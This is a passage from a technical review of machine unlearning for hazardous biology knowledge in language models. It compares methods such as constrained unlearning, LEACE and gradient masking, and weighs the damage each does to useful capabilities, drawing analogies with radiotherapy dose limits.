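A declared rule can still be hard to apply. If one of 20 runs breaches the limit, the true breach rate could be from about 0.1% to 25%, so 20 runs are too few to tell whether it is below 10%. Telling a 5% rate from a 12% rate with reasonable reliability would take roughly 250 runs at each checkpoint. That is practical for a small model and a method that needs little compute, but probably not for a frontier model.

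### Limits built into training

Machine-learning researchers have their own versions of the rule that maximises tumour control within fixed limits. Most unlearning methods add the forget loss to the retain loss with a fixed weight, so enough forgetting can pay for any amount of damage. Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, replace the weight with a limit:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) \le (1+\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta_0)$$

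Here $\theta_0$ is the original weights and $\alpha$ is the tolerated rise in retain loss. The forget loss falls as the model's scores for possible next tokens become more equal, so the model ends up with no preferred answer. During training, a multiplier sets how much the retain loss counts. The multiplier rises while the retain loss is over the limit and falls, to no lower than zero, while the loss is under the limit.

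On TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, the method raised Llama-3.2-3B's forget success (a combined score between 0 and 1) from 0.08 to 0.91. Model utility also rose slightly, from 0.66 to 0.68. A model retrained without the forget set had a forget success of only 0.69, so by the reference-model standard the method made the model forget too much.

The results on MUSE's news articles were less reassuring. On Llama-2-7B, the constrained method did the most damage of the five methods, although it was designed to limit damage. The model's score on questions about the retain set fell from 0.555 to 0.397, while the other four methods left it between 0.455 and 0.516. Part of this difference arose because the constrained method also removed the most. With the larger Llama-2-13B, the score rose from 0.430 to 0.452. The limit applied to the average training loss on retained text, but the test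 measured answers to questions. Planners know from V20 that limiting one number doesn't control the others, so a developer has to check the limit on the test that matters.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, turn the problem round. At every training step they demand a set amount of forgetting, then look for the change in weights that costs the retained data least. They also derive a test for when some cost is unavoidable. Let $\phi$ be the angle between the forget gradient and the retain gradient, the directions in which changing the weights raises each loss fastest. Let $q$ be the forgetting demanded, as a share of the most that a step of the permitted size could achieve. Their condition for unavoidable damage is then equivalent to

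$$\cos\phi > \sqrt{1-q^2}.$$

If the developer demands half of the maximum, damage is unavoidable when the angle is under 30 degrees, and that threshold rises to about 53 degrees if the developer demands 80%. More aggressive steps therefore damage data that gentler ones could spare. The test holds only for one small step, so it can't rule out later repair. It still gives a developer an early warning, much as a scan does when the region to be treated overlaps a salivary gland.

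A single limit on the average retain loss still lets gains in one useful subject offset losses in another. Boero, Nixon and Ribeiro (2026), in *Learning Samples Importance*, prevent this by setting a separate limit for every example. Each limit has its own multiplier, which estimates how much tightening or loosening that limit would change the best achievable result. In their unlearning experiment, also on TOFU, the limits applied to the examples to be forgotten, and the retained data were protected only on average. A developer who wanted to protect useful knowledge would instead put the limits on domains such as clinical virology and network security. The multipliers would then show which domain's limit was restricting removal the most, which people need to know when they argue over whether a limit is too strict.

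### Erasing a concept with the smallest change

Linear concept erasure starts from the opposite priority, with complete removal as a fixed requirement. The method in *LEACE* (2023) changes a model's activations $x$ as little as possible, on average, while making sure that no linear classifier can detect a chosen concept. A linear classifier decides from a weighted sum of the activations. For a concept $z$ with two values, such as male and female, the problem is

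$$\min_r\; \mathbb{E}\lVert r(x)-x\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[r(x)\mid z=1]=\mathbb{E}[r(x)\mid z=0].$$

The paper proves that equal averages are both necessary and sufficient to prevent every linear classifier from doing better than a constant guess. The solution is a formula, so it needs no gradual training. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, deletes the direction that separates the two averages, and then undoes the rescaling.

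How much capability a model loses depends on how much it uses the erased concept. After the researchers erased gender from the activations that the language model BERT produced for short biographies, a classifier's accuracy at predicting people's professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, at every layer of LLaMA-7B, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69, while erasing parts of speech with an older method raised it to 3.24. Even the smallest change to the activations that erases a concept can therefore do a lot of damage, because a small change in a direction the model relies on may matter more than a large one elsewhere.

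*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) adds a constraint closer to an organ limit. Its method also removes all linear traces of the concept, but must preserve the linear relation between the activations and one named task. This constraint tends to keep more accuracy on the task when the task and the concept are strongly correlated.

Correlation also limits what any such method can achieve, as He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. They wanted to share data derived from chest X-rays so that others could detect a collapsed lung, without revealing whether the patient had a chest tube, which doctors often use to treat one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung and 10% of those without one do. Suppose also that the tube leaves no trace among patients with the same diagnosis, so that the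 average activations are $m_1$ with a collapsed lung and $m_0$ without. Erasing the tube across all patients then requires

$$0.8\,m_1 + 0.2\,m_0 = 0.1\,m_1 + 0.9\,m_0,$$

which holds only if $m_1 = m_0$. A linear classifier could then no longer detect the collapsed lung. The developer has to give up the useful signal or leave some trace of the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. In their tests on hospital X-rays, the tube did remain detectable within diagnoses after LEACE. A modified version that erased it separately within each diagnosis recovered most of the lost accuracy, and left about as much of a trace as LEACE had.

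LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers, so a nonlinear classifier may still detect the concept. LEACE also needs labels for the concept it erases. Gender and chest tubes have labels, but knowledge of how to grow a pathogen consists of many facts and skills that nobody has fully listed.

### A gray has no counterpart in training

Radiotherapists can pool results from thousands of patients because a gray is the same amount of energy per kilogram in any hospital. But a hundred unlearning steps can affect two models very differently, even when both learned from the same data.

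Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then had each model unlearn the dataset that had taught it to refuse harmful requests. In a small Qwen model that had learned the refusals first, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 5.3, and accuracy on school mathematics rose by about 2 points. When the same model had learned the refusals last, the same "dose" lowered the log-probability by only 0.5, and mathematics accuracy fell by 55 points. For linear regression, they proved that the gap between two models trained on the same data in different orders grows exponentially with the number of unlearning steps.

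Activation steering comes closer to having a dose, because a developer can turn its strength up or down. It adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports that the intended effect and the side effects generally grow together as the strength increases. But *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes the current choice of strength as ad hoc, and reports that too little fails to change behaviour while too much degrades the model.

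The decision rules don't need a unit, so the lack of one matters less than it seems. The curve that Hoffmann and colleagues want to show patients plots tumour control against injury, with dose on neither axis. A developer can likewise plot damage against removal strength and ignore the steps. *Where, What, and How to Forget* compares three methods at a WMDP accuracy of about 39% to 40%. At that level, Qwen3-8B lost 2.5 MMLU points with the paper's own method, 4.9 with a method that acts on activations and 10.6 with gradient ascent.

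Researchers can also hold the damage constant. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) proposes blending the weights from before and after unlearning until every method retains the same useful performance, then comparing how much of the targeted knowledge each has removed. *GRU* (2025) does this at 85%, 90% and 95% retention. Radiotherapy makes much the same comparison, since its therapeutic index is commonly the chance of a tumour response at a fixed level of injury, according to *The Biologically Effective Particle Number Ratio (BPNR)* (2025). The same paper warns that although dose is measured in a physical unit, the index depends strongly on how researchers summarise an uneven dose.

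A radiotherapy planner knows the dose in every voxel before treatment starts, but a developer has to run the unlearning to find out what it damages. The advance predictions by Su and colleagues are only a rough substitute. Even after the run, a test covers only a small sample of what the model knew. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* calls for evaluation beyond fixed benchmarks for this reason. A large random sample can show roughly how common severe losses are, but not which untested items they affect.

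### Damage that more training can repair

Doctors can do little to restore a salivary gland that doesn't recover by itself, but a developer can retrain a model on the virology it lost. Damage therefore doesn't always build up steadily during unlearning, and a model can even score higher on useful questions afterward than before, as Llama-3.2-3B did on TOFU. A fitted complication curve would describe such a model badly because it assumes that more dose never means less injury. It would also fit poorly if a skill stayed steady for a while and then collapsed.

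One answer is to treat repair as part of the method and measure removal and damage only after repair is complete, because the trade-off that matters is the one in the released model. Repair can also undo the removal, as it did when researchers tried to fix knowledge holes by retraining.

Developers' ability to repair a model and try again is also a reason for stricter limits. Doctors accept some risk of injury partly because they get only one attempt at a treatment that can't wait. A developer whose model breaches the virology limit can usually work on it for another week, so a 12% breach rate across runs would be a poor excuse for releasing a model that breached the limit.

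### Scores without outcomes

The limit of about 25 Gy for the parotid glands is based on measurements of how much saliva patients produced. Unlearning has no comparable evidence. Nobody has shown how many more mistakes nurses make when the model they use loses 10 points in virology, or how much less likely an attack becomes when a model's WMDP score falls to 30%. Barez and colleagues accept that simple measures of unlearning are useful for tracking progress but consider them "not suitable for real-world safety circumstances".

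Radiotherapy's first limits were also based on expert opinion, and several held up well. Biosecurity specialists and clinicians could agree on provisional limits for unlearning and set a date to review them. This would be better than having no limits, as now, as long as nobody mistakes the first numbers for measurements.

But radiotherapists could correct their guesses because they see thousands of injured and cured patients every year. Developers could collect data on the equivalent of injuries, which is lost useful capability, because people use these models for useful work all the time. They can't do the same for cures, because large biological attacks are so rare that even a removal that halved the risk might not show up in decades of records. For the foreseeable future, any curve linking removal strength to safety will have to be based on indirect evidence, which will limit the reliability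 of any rule that multiplies or subtracts the probabilities of cure and injury.

Outcome records alone can also mislead. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *A marginal structural model for normal tissue complication probability* that most complication models predict a patient's risk from the DVH, and few address the causal question of how safe a different plan would have been. A hospital that chose a heavily unlearned model might differ from others in its staff and patients, so comparing error rates between hospitals would not isolate the effect of the lost virology knowledge.

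### Who loses and who is protected

In radiotherapy, the same patient risks a dry mouth and may be cured, so it makes sense to combine both in one number and let the patient choose a point on the curve. With unlearning, nurses and virology students lose part of a useful tool, while the protection goes to everyone, including people who have never used a language model. No single person can make this trade on their own behalf. Asking the nurses and students for consent wouldn't settle it either, because if they refused unlearning, other people would bear the risk.

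Public decisions often harm some people to protect others, so this difference doesn't rule out borrowing the rules, but it does affect which rule to borrow. A sum or a product lets tiny benefits to many people outweigh a severe loss to a few who have no say. A separate limit for each protected domain guarantees those few some protection whatever the total. The Dutch rule for proton therapy also carries over fairly well, because it compares two plans that are equally good at controlling the tumour. A developer who has two methods with the same removal strength can ask whether the gentler one reduces damage enough to justify its cost, without having to weigh harm to nurses against the risk of pandemics.

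The developer also has a stake in which capabilities are lost. A company that sells a model to hospitals has a commercial reason to limit damage to the model's medical capability, and less reason to protect a subject that few customers pay for. If the company also sets the limits on damage, it may mainly protect the profitable subjects.

### Data that would settle the matter

A randomised experiment could test whether the power mean is worth using. Researchers would prepare two unlearned models with the same average capability loss in clinical virology, one with the loss spread evenly across topics and the other with it concentrated in a few. They would then randomly assign nurses or laboratory staff to use one of these models or the original. If the two unlearned models led to equally many mistakes on realistic tasks, the plain average would be good enough. If the model with concentrated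 loss led to more, the difference would give a first estimate of the power mean's exponent. Detecting a rise in mistakes from 10% to 15% would take about 700 tasks per model, and more if each person did several.

For removal, the best available substitute for real attacks is probably a similar experiment with harmless laboratory work of comparable difficulty. Untrained volunteers would attempt the work with models at different removal strengths. If their success fell steadily as removal increased, each extra point of removal would add some protection. If it stayed level until removal passed 90% and then dropped, the early and middle checkpoints in the invented example would offer almost no protection, and the case for accepting a higher breach risk would be much stronger.

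Researchers would also need to publish item-by-item results from many runs on several models, so that others could fit a breach curve on some models and test it on the rest. Complication models have often failed this kind of test when applied at a different hospital. Rinberg and colleagues found similar damage across models, which is encouraging, but they measured average accuracy, not how often runs went wrong. If breach rates did not carry over from one model to another, developers would have to estimate them separately for every model, which would take hundreds of runs each time.

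## Whether dangerous and useful knowledge can be separated

A limit on damage to a model's useful knowledge of virology is worth setting only if some method can meet it, and researchers disagree about how low the damage can go. Some attribute most of it to crude methods and expect it to shrink as methods improve. Others think that dangerous and useful knowledge share structure inside a model, so removing enough of the dangerous knowledge will always damage the useful knowledge. If the second group is right, the damage has a minimum, and a developer who sets a limit below it can meet that limit only by leaving the dangerous knowledge in place.

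Both sides can accept that some facts are both dangerous and useful. The WMDP biology questions cover viral vectors, which gene therapy also relies on, and no method can both keep a fact and remove it. The two sides disagree about different facts that a model may represent in similar ways, such as how smallpox spreads and how measles spreads. Entanglement is the degree to which two bodies of knowledge share structure inside a model. Su and colleagues found that damage falls with distance from the forget set, which fits either view because a crude method would also damage the nearest subjects most.

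There is good evidence that crude methods cause some of the damage. Rathi and Radford found that filtering out tokens instead of whole documents preserves more of a model's knowledge of biology for the same loss of medical knowledge. Medicine and biology are equally close whichever method is used, so document filtering must have done some damage that a more precise method could avoid. But even token filtering weakened biology slightly, so the result doesn't show that the damage could fall to zero.

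### How to measure entanglement

Zhao and colleagues proposed a score that compares how widely each set of examples scatters with how far apart the two sets lie. They take the list of activations $\phi$ that a network produces for each example just before its last layer, and compute

$$\text{ES} = \frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\lVert\phi_i-\mu_R\rVert^2+\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}\lVert\phi_j-\mu_S\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{2}\left(\lVert\mu_R-\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\mu_S-\mu\rVert^2\right)}.$$

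$R$ is the retain set and $S$ the forget set, $\mu_R$ and $\mu_S$ are their average activations, and $\mu$ is the average over all examples. Suppose each example has a single activation, with the retain examples at 0 and 2 and the forget examples at 10 and 12. Each set has a variance of 1, and its average is 5 away from the overall average, so the score is $2/25 = 0.08$. If the forget examples are at 2 and 4 instead, the score rises to 2. Later researchers call this the variance entanglement score.

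Zhao and colleagues used it to build forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high entanglement. Every unlearning method they tried matched a retrained model less well when entanglement was high. Methods that give the forgotten images wrong labels did especially badly, probably because they also lead the model to mislabel similar images it should keep. But the sets contained different images, and the highly entangled ones may have been harder to forget for other reasons.

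The score also reduces each set to an average and a spread. If the forget examples formed a ring around the retain examples, the two averages would be the same and the score would be infinite, even though a simple rule could tell the sets apart. Two other measures compare the whole distributions. Maximum mean discrepancy compares how similar examples are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets. The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both sets onto many random lines and measures how far the points of one set would have to move to match the other.

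Entanglement can also help predict what a model will still reveal after unlearning. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) describes a predictor based on how entangled the knowledge in a prompt is. It scores up to 0.834 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, more entangled facts were easier to recall after one unlearning method and harder to recall after another, so a developer can't tell what will go wrong from a high entanglement score alone.

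### Preparing a model for removal

A developer who controls training can try to keep dangerous and useful knowledge apart from the start. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) do this with selective gradient masking (SGTM), which reserves a small part of the model for the subject to be removed. In their main experiment, they trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology (3.7% of the text) as the subject to be removed. In every layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units that process each token separately.

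The developer then trains the model differently on three groups of articles. On articles labelled as biology, the model uses all its weights to make predictions, but the training step changes only the reserved ones. On a random tenth of the other articles, the developer temporarily sets the reserved weights to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. The remaining nine tenths get ordinary training, which can change any weight. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently, which removes much of the model's knowledge of biology.

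The articles used for ordinary training include some biology that the labels missed, such as passages in medical articles. A filter using the same labels would leave this material in, and the model would learn from it. With gradient masking, the reserved weights already respond more strongly to biology, so they also absorb most of the unlabelled biology.

Shilov and colleagues measured this effect in smaller models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the knowledge to be removed. In one test, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label. After removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount. The share that leaked into the other weights shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

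### Six models with graded separation

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, used gradient masking to train models on the same data but with different degrees of entanglement. They trained six 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia, applying masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps. They left the reserved weights in place, then ran ordinary unlearning methods that used no information about how each model was trained.

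The variance entanglement score and the two distribution measures all showed biology becoming more separate from the other subjects as the share of masked steps grew. Most of the change came between 40% and 60%, so three models were more entangled and three were less so. Biology separated less from its closest neighbours (medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment) than from the rest of Wikipedia.

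The researchers then tried to remove biology from each model in three ways. Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology, especially on the tokens the model predicts most confidently, while also training on the retain set. Weight divergence regularisation trains on the retain set while pushing the weights as far as possible from their original values. The third method was RMU. For each method, they tried four to six settings with five random seeds, and compared damage at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which is about a 50% rise in perplexity ($e^{0.4} \approx 1.49$).

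The table compares the less entangled models with the most entangled one. The unlearning did not use the neighbouring subjects, so it did nothing to protect them.

| Method | Damage to the retain set | Damage to neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times lower, with overlapping errors | Slightly lower, with overlapping errors |
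| RMU | About 4 times lower, with one model out of order | No clear order |

The last column matters most for dangerous biology, because the knowledge at risk there is ordinary virology and medicine rather than geography. Only weighted gradient ascent has a clear result in that column. Wybitul and colleagues suggest that RMU's damage to neighbouring subjects was too small to detect any order.

These results offer some support to both sides. Changing the model while keeping the data and unlearning method fixed reduced the damage, so crude methods can't be the whole explanation. But the damage to the retain set was about a hundred times smaller under RMU than under weight divergence regularisation, so in this experiment a developer would have gained far more by changing the method than by reducing entanglement.

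Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone. Masking alters training and may have changed other properties that make unlearning easier, such as where the knowledge is stored. If masking gathered biology knowledge into a few weights, an unlearning method could disturb those weights and leave the others alone, even if the activations were as entangled as before. They also trained only one model for each share of masked steps, so the error estimates don't include the variation between training runs. The experiment is still better evidence than earlier studies, which varied the data or the unlearning method.

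### What gradient masking gains and costs

Shilov and colleagues also tested gradient masking as a removal method against two filters, a weak one that discarded only biology articles and a strict one that also discarded articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They wanted to see whether gradient masking could remove as much of the targeted knowledge while preserving more of the rest.

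Each method's trade-off curve plots its loss on biology against its loss on retained subjects over the course of training. At any given loss on retained subjects, the gradient-masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model, whether the retained subjects were general or close to biology. Its higher biology loss was spread over many tokens instead of coming from a few extreme failures.

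To make the losses easier to interpret, the researchers converted each one into the compute an ordinary model would need to reach it. A penalty of 38% means that an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 38% less compute.

| Subjects | Gradient masking | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95–96% | 95–96% |
| Close to biology | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General | 5–6% | −10% | −15% |

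Shilov and colleagues give the general penalty of gradient masking as 6% in some places in their paper and 5% in another. The filters have negative penalties on general subjects because the compute that would have gone into training on discarded articles went into more training on everything else.

Gradient masking looks less dominant in the table than in the curves, because comparing methods at the same retain loss can mean comparing a finished gradient-masked model with a partly trained filtered one. Among the finished models, gradient masking removed more biology knowledge than the weak filter but kept much less medicine and chemistry. Its advantage over the strict filter is clearer, since it removed at least as much biology with much less damage to nearby subjects. It therefore suits a developer who needs more removal than a weak filter provides and would otherwise have to discard whole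 neighbouring subjects.

Shilov and colleagues then retrained each model on a mixture that was half biology, to see how soon it would predict biology as well as an ordinary model. The gradient-masked and strictly filtered models each took 350 steps (92 million biology tokens). The weakly filtered model took 325 steps (85 million tokens), and a model unlearned with RMU took only 50 (13 million). The gradient-masked model was slightly worse in general, which could explain part of its resistance to relearning. When the researchers matched the models on general loss before retraining, it took about as long as the weakly filtered model.

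A developer who wants to keep a full version for trusted users faces another problem. The gradient-masked model was already poor at biology before removal, with a penalty of 85%. A looser version reduced this penalty to 30% and still had a penalty of 88% after removal, so the developer can accept somewhat weaker removal to get a more useful full model.

### Larger models and hazardous subjects

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to models of up to 5 billion parameters. They gave each model a small removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. At every size, a model without the modules for the unwanted subjects performed much like one trained on filtered data. As model size increased, the models with modules removed fell further behind ordinary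 models on the removed subjects but not on the others.

This result is encouraging about size but is weaker evidence about virology, because virology was the subject Roland and colleagues kept in the runs that varied size. They also measured general performance on a broad mixture of web text, code and scientific papers, so an average could hide damage to ordinary biology. They warn that when dangerous and useful capabilities overlap substantially, "clean separation may be impossible regardless of method".

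Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to the real problem in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. They added eight new experts to every such layer of a trained model, copied from the experts used most for hazardous text relative to general text. They then trained the model further, using hazardous text to update only the new experts and the router, and general text to train the original experts without the new ones. Finally, they deleted the new experts and removed what was left with a light round of RMU.

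Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score on WMDP's biology questions fell from 83.2% to 32.4%, and its MMLU score fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. The abstract reports an MMLU drop of less than 3 points, which includes only the effect of deleting the experts. The rest of the procedure lowered the score by another 2.3 points.

Most of the drop in MMLU scores came from subjects related to the hazardous biology being removed. Across the three models tested, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop. For Qwen, those shares imply a loss of 20 to 26 points in the ten subjects and only about 2 points elsewhere. The method was designed to separate hazardous biology from everything else, but it also removed a good deal of ordinary biology and medicine.

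Results on Gemma-4-26B-A4B, another of the three models, are consistent with both views. RMU alone and the new method removed similar amounts of hazardous biology and left the model with almost the same score on the ten subjects (60.4% and 59.8%). An unavoidable minimum loss would explain why two different methods gave such similar scores. But both methods used the same forget set, which includes plenty of harmless biology, so the scores may be similar only because both methods removed the material the developers chose.

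When the new method targeted hacking instead, Gemma's score on school mathematics fell from 71.4% to 53.6%. Entesari and colleagues' constrained method removed slightly more hacking knowledge and left the mathematics score at 69.8%, so most of that damage was avoidable. However, *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that none of the methods it tested on harmless stand-ins both withstood attempts to restore a capability and left dual-use skills intact.

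### A theoretical floor in image generators

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) make the most explicit argument for a floor in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, which studies the removal of concepts such as "dog" from Stable Diffusion v1.4, a model that generates images from written prompts. They first measured how much of a concept's range of activations is shared with related concepts. For each concept they used 50 prompts that differed only in the concept's name, and recorded the activations at one layer halfway through generation. A dog activation counted as shared if an activation for a related concept, such as "puppy", was no farther from it than the typical distance between two dog activations. The shared fraction, $\kappa$, was 0.89 for dogs and 0.27 for castles.

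They then proved that, under certain assumptions,

$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa(1-\varepsilon)}{L}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the highest chance that any prompt still produces the removed concept, and $\gamma$ is the average distance activations for other concepts are allowed to move. $L$ is the most the chance of producing a concept can change per unit of movement.

Before removal, a suitable prompt produces a dog almost every time. To reduce that chance to $\varepsilon$, the activations have to move by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. Other concepts share a fraction $\kappa$ of the same range, so according to the proof, their activations move by at least $\kappa(1-\varepsilon)/L$ on average. Complete removal can therefore leave other concepts unchanged only if nothing overlaps. The minimum movement for complete removal is $0.89/L$ for dogs and $0.27/L$ for castles.

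The proof assumes that small changes in activations cause only small changes in the generator's output. It also assumes that successful removal moves every activation in the target's range by some minimum distance, whichever prompt produced it. Wang and colleagues found both assumptions consistent with their measurements, and checked the second on six methods that removed horses. The proof relies heavily on the second assumption, which might not hold for a better method. Such a method might use information elsewhere in the network to tell a donkey prompt from a horse prompt, and move only the activations produced by the horse prompt.

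The theorem also bounds how far activations move, which is different from how much pictures are damaged. The smoothness assumption sets a maximum on how much a picture changes when activations move, but no minimum. The activations for a donkey could therefore move without spoiling the picture of it, so only experiments can show whether the damage occurs.

In the experiments, it often did. The next table shows results for STEREO, one of the most aggressive of the 13 methods tested. The preservation score measures how reliably the generator still draws related concepts, and the original generator's score is set at 100.

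| Concept removed | Overlap ($\kappa$) | Preservation score | Movement of related activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 31.96 | 75.9 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.60 | 234.2 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.71 | 233.4 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.75 | 240.9 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 1.81 | 257.0 |

After STEREO removed dogs, the generator could hardly draw puppies or labradors. The overlap was 3.3 times as large for dogs as for castles, and related activations moved 3.4 times as much, which is close to the proportional increase in the formula.

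Yet most of STEREO's damage was probably avoidable. Averaged over the five concepts, STEREO stopped the generator from drawing the named concept 99.8% of the time, with a preservation score of 18.0. Another method, SLD, stopped it 99.6% of the time, with a preservation score of 58.8. SLD was also better at blocking prompts that hinted at the concept without naming it, with 0.5% still producing it compared with 3.5% for STEREO. None of the 13 methods combined a removal rate above 90% with a preservation score above 80. A floor on the damage could explain this, but so could flaws in the 13 methods.

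Five further concepts showed a much weaker trend. As overlap rose from 0.37 to 0.83, the average preservation score of four methods fell only from 65.0 to 58.8. A concept's overlap also depends on the generator and the stage of generation at which it is measured. For castles, it was 0.27 in Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 0.72 in SDXL, a newer generator, but it rose to 0.77 in v1.4 when the researchers measured it at an earlier stage. The researchers rely on the ranking of concepts within one generator, which was more stable.

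Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, prove a related result for models that handle images and text. If a developer adds facts to a trained model by fine-tuning, restoring the earlier weights removes those facts without losing useful knowledge. But they prove that, under their assumptions, successfully removing knowledge from the original training always removes some useful knowledge too. Their lower bound on this loss grows faster than the amount of forgetting, so the last part of a removal may cause the greatest loss.

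In one set of experiments, models lost facts learned in fine-tuning much faster than facts learned in their original training. Benchmarks such as TOFU, which use invented facts added by fine-tuning, may therefore make knowledge look easier to separate than it would be for real knowledge about pathogens.

### How far this applies to frontier models

Wybitul and colleagues used models thousands of times smaller than frontier models, and they measured prediction loss because models that small can't answer difficult questions. The trends with size are mostly favourable. Gradient masking leaked less in larger models, and modules still matched filtering at 5 billion parameters. But nobody has measured how entanglement changes with size, and a larger model may be better at working out dangerous facts from harmless ones.

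The choice of subject is probably a bigger problem than size. Biology differs from most of Wikipedia in vocabulary and content, but a dangerous virology paper may differ from a harmless one in only a few paragraphs. When Wybitul and colleagues looked at neighbouring subjects, separation was less complete and its benefits less certain. Most of the damage to Jin and colleagues' much larger models was also in biology and health. Results from image generators are even weaker evidence, because drawing a donkey is a very different skill from explaining how a vaccine works.

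On present evidence, crude methods cause a large part of the damage, and entanglement very likely makes it worse. Nobody has shown how much loss is unavoidable when hazardous biology is removed, or that any is unavoidable beyond the facts that are both dangerous and useful. A developer shouldn't excuse a 20-point loss in medicine as unavoidable just because the subjects are closely related.

### An experiment that could decide

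Researchers could extend Wybitul and colleagues' design to a narrower target, such as removing knowledge of laboratory methods for one family of harmless viruses while keeping knowledge of the rest of virology. Before training, specialists would list the facts to remove and the facts to keep, and set aside any that belonged on both lists. Researchers would then train models of several sizes, with several runs at each level of entanglement.

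They would also need two ways of producing those levels, such as gradient masking and a training penalty that pushes apart the activations for the two subjects without confining either subject to particular weights. If less entanglement meant less damage with both methods, the location of the knowledge would no longer be a convincing explanation.

The next step would be to tune every unlearning method equally well and compare damage at the same removal strength, testing each question in many phrasings so that shallow suppression didn't count as removal. If better methods reduced the damage in highly entangled models to the level in separated ones, crude methods were the main cause. If very different methods all stopped improving at about the same damage, and that level rose with entanglement, a floor on the damage would be the better explanation. This wouldn't prove the floor exists, because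 someone might later invent a better method, but a single model with complete removal and no damage would refute it for that target.

The quickest way to look for such a model would be to have specialists delete only the listed target facts from the training text, then train a model from scratch on the rest. If it knew all of the protected virology and none of the target facts, the two would be separable in principle, and any floor on the damage would apply only to models that had already learned both. Developers could then avoid the damage by deleting the target facts before training. If the model worked out the target facts anyway, developers would have to remove some of the protected virology too, or accept that the model could still work out the dangerous knowledge.

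## Whether removal lasts long enough to justify the damage

Users lose useful knowledge as soon as a developer releases an unlearned model, but the protection may not last. If unlearning only suppressed the dangerous knowledge, someone who can retrain the model may be able to restore it with little effort. The model would then give a nurse wrong answers about viruses without providing much lasting protection, so a low WMDP score at release can't by itself justify the damage.

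The risk that removal will be undone is greatest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that at most a few hundred steps of further training consistently undid earlier safeguards.

To check whether a model has lost knowledge or only suppressed it, researchers retrain the unlearned model on some of the facts it should have forgotten, then ask about unrelated facts it should also have forgotten but that the retraining left out. If the model had lost those other facts, the retraining couldn't bring them back. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, describe an earlier experiment in which the model could answer those questions again.

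### One requirement for damage and recovery

In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Drew Proud and Nick Fram of the AI company Reflection combine the two concerns in one requirement. An edit that changes a model's weights from $\theta_0$ to $\theta$ passes only if

$$\Delta U_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\theta_0) \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \max_{a\in\mathcal{A}(B),\, f\in\mathcal{F}} M_f\big(\text{cast}(a(\theta))\big) \le \tau.$$

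The first condition limits the loss of useful capability to $\epsilon$. In the second, $M_f$ is the model's score on the targeted capability in test format $f$, and $a$ is any recovery attempt within a budget $B$. The function "cast" rounds the weights to the precision at which people will run the model. The edit fails if any attempt within the budget raises the score above $\tau$ in any format.

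Proud and Fram applied the requirement to harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, in models with 67 million to 8 billion parameters. The stand-ins were facts about geography and film directors, and the ability to program in Perl. For Perl, the skills to protect were programming in Python and Bash. The requirement allowed the share of test programs that worked to fall by less than 0.10 in each of those two languages, and the loss on general text to rise by less than 0.05 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), which is about a 5% rise in perplexity. No method they tested met the whole requirement.

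### Stopping in time

To measure Perl ability, Proud and Fram had Qwen3-8B attempt 33 problems four times each and ran the programs it wrote. The original model succeeded in 124 of 132 attempts (93.9%). In one run that applied RMU to all 36 layers, successes declined gradually to 60 (45.5%) by step 367, then dropped to 15 (11.4%) by step 373. A developer who saved the model every 50 steps would have missed this sudden drop.

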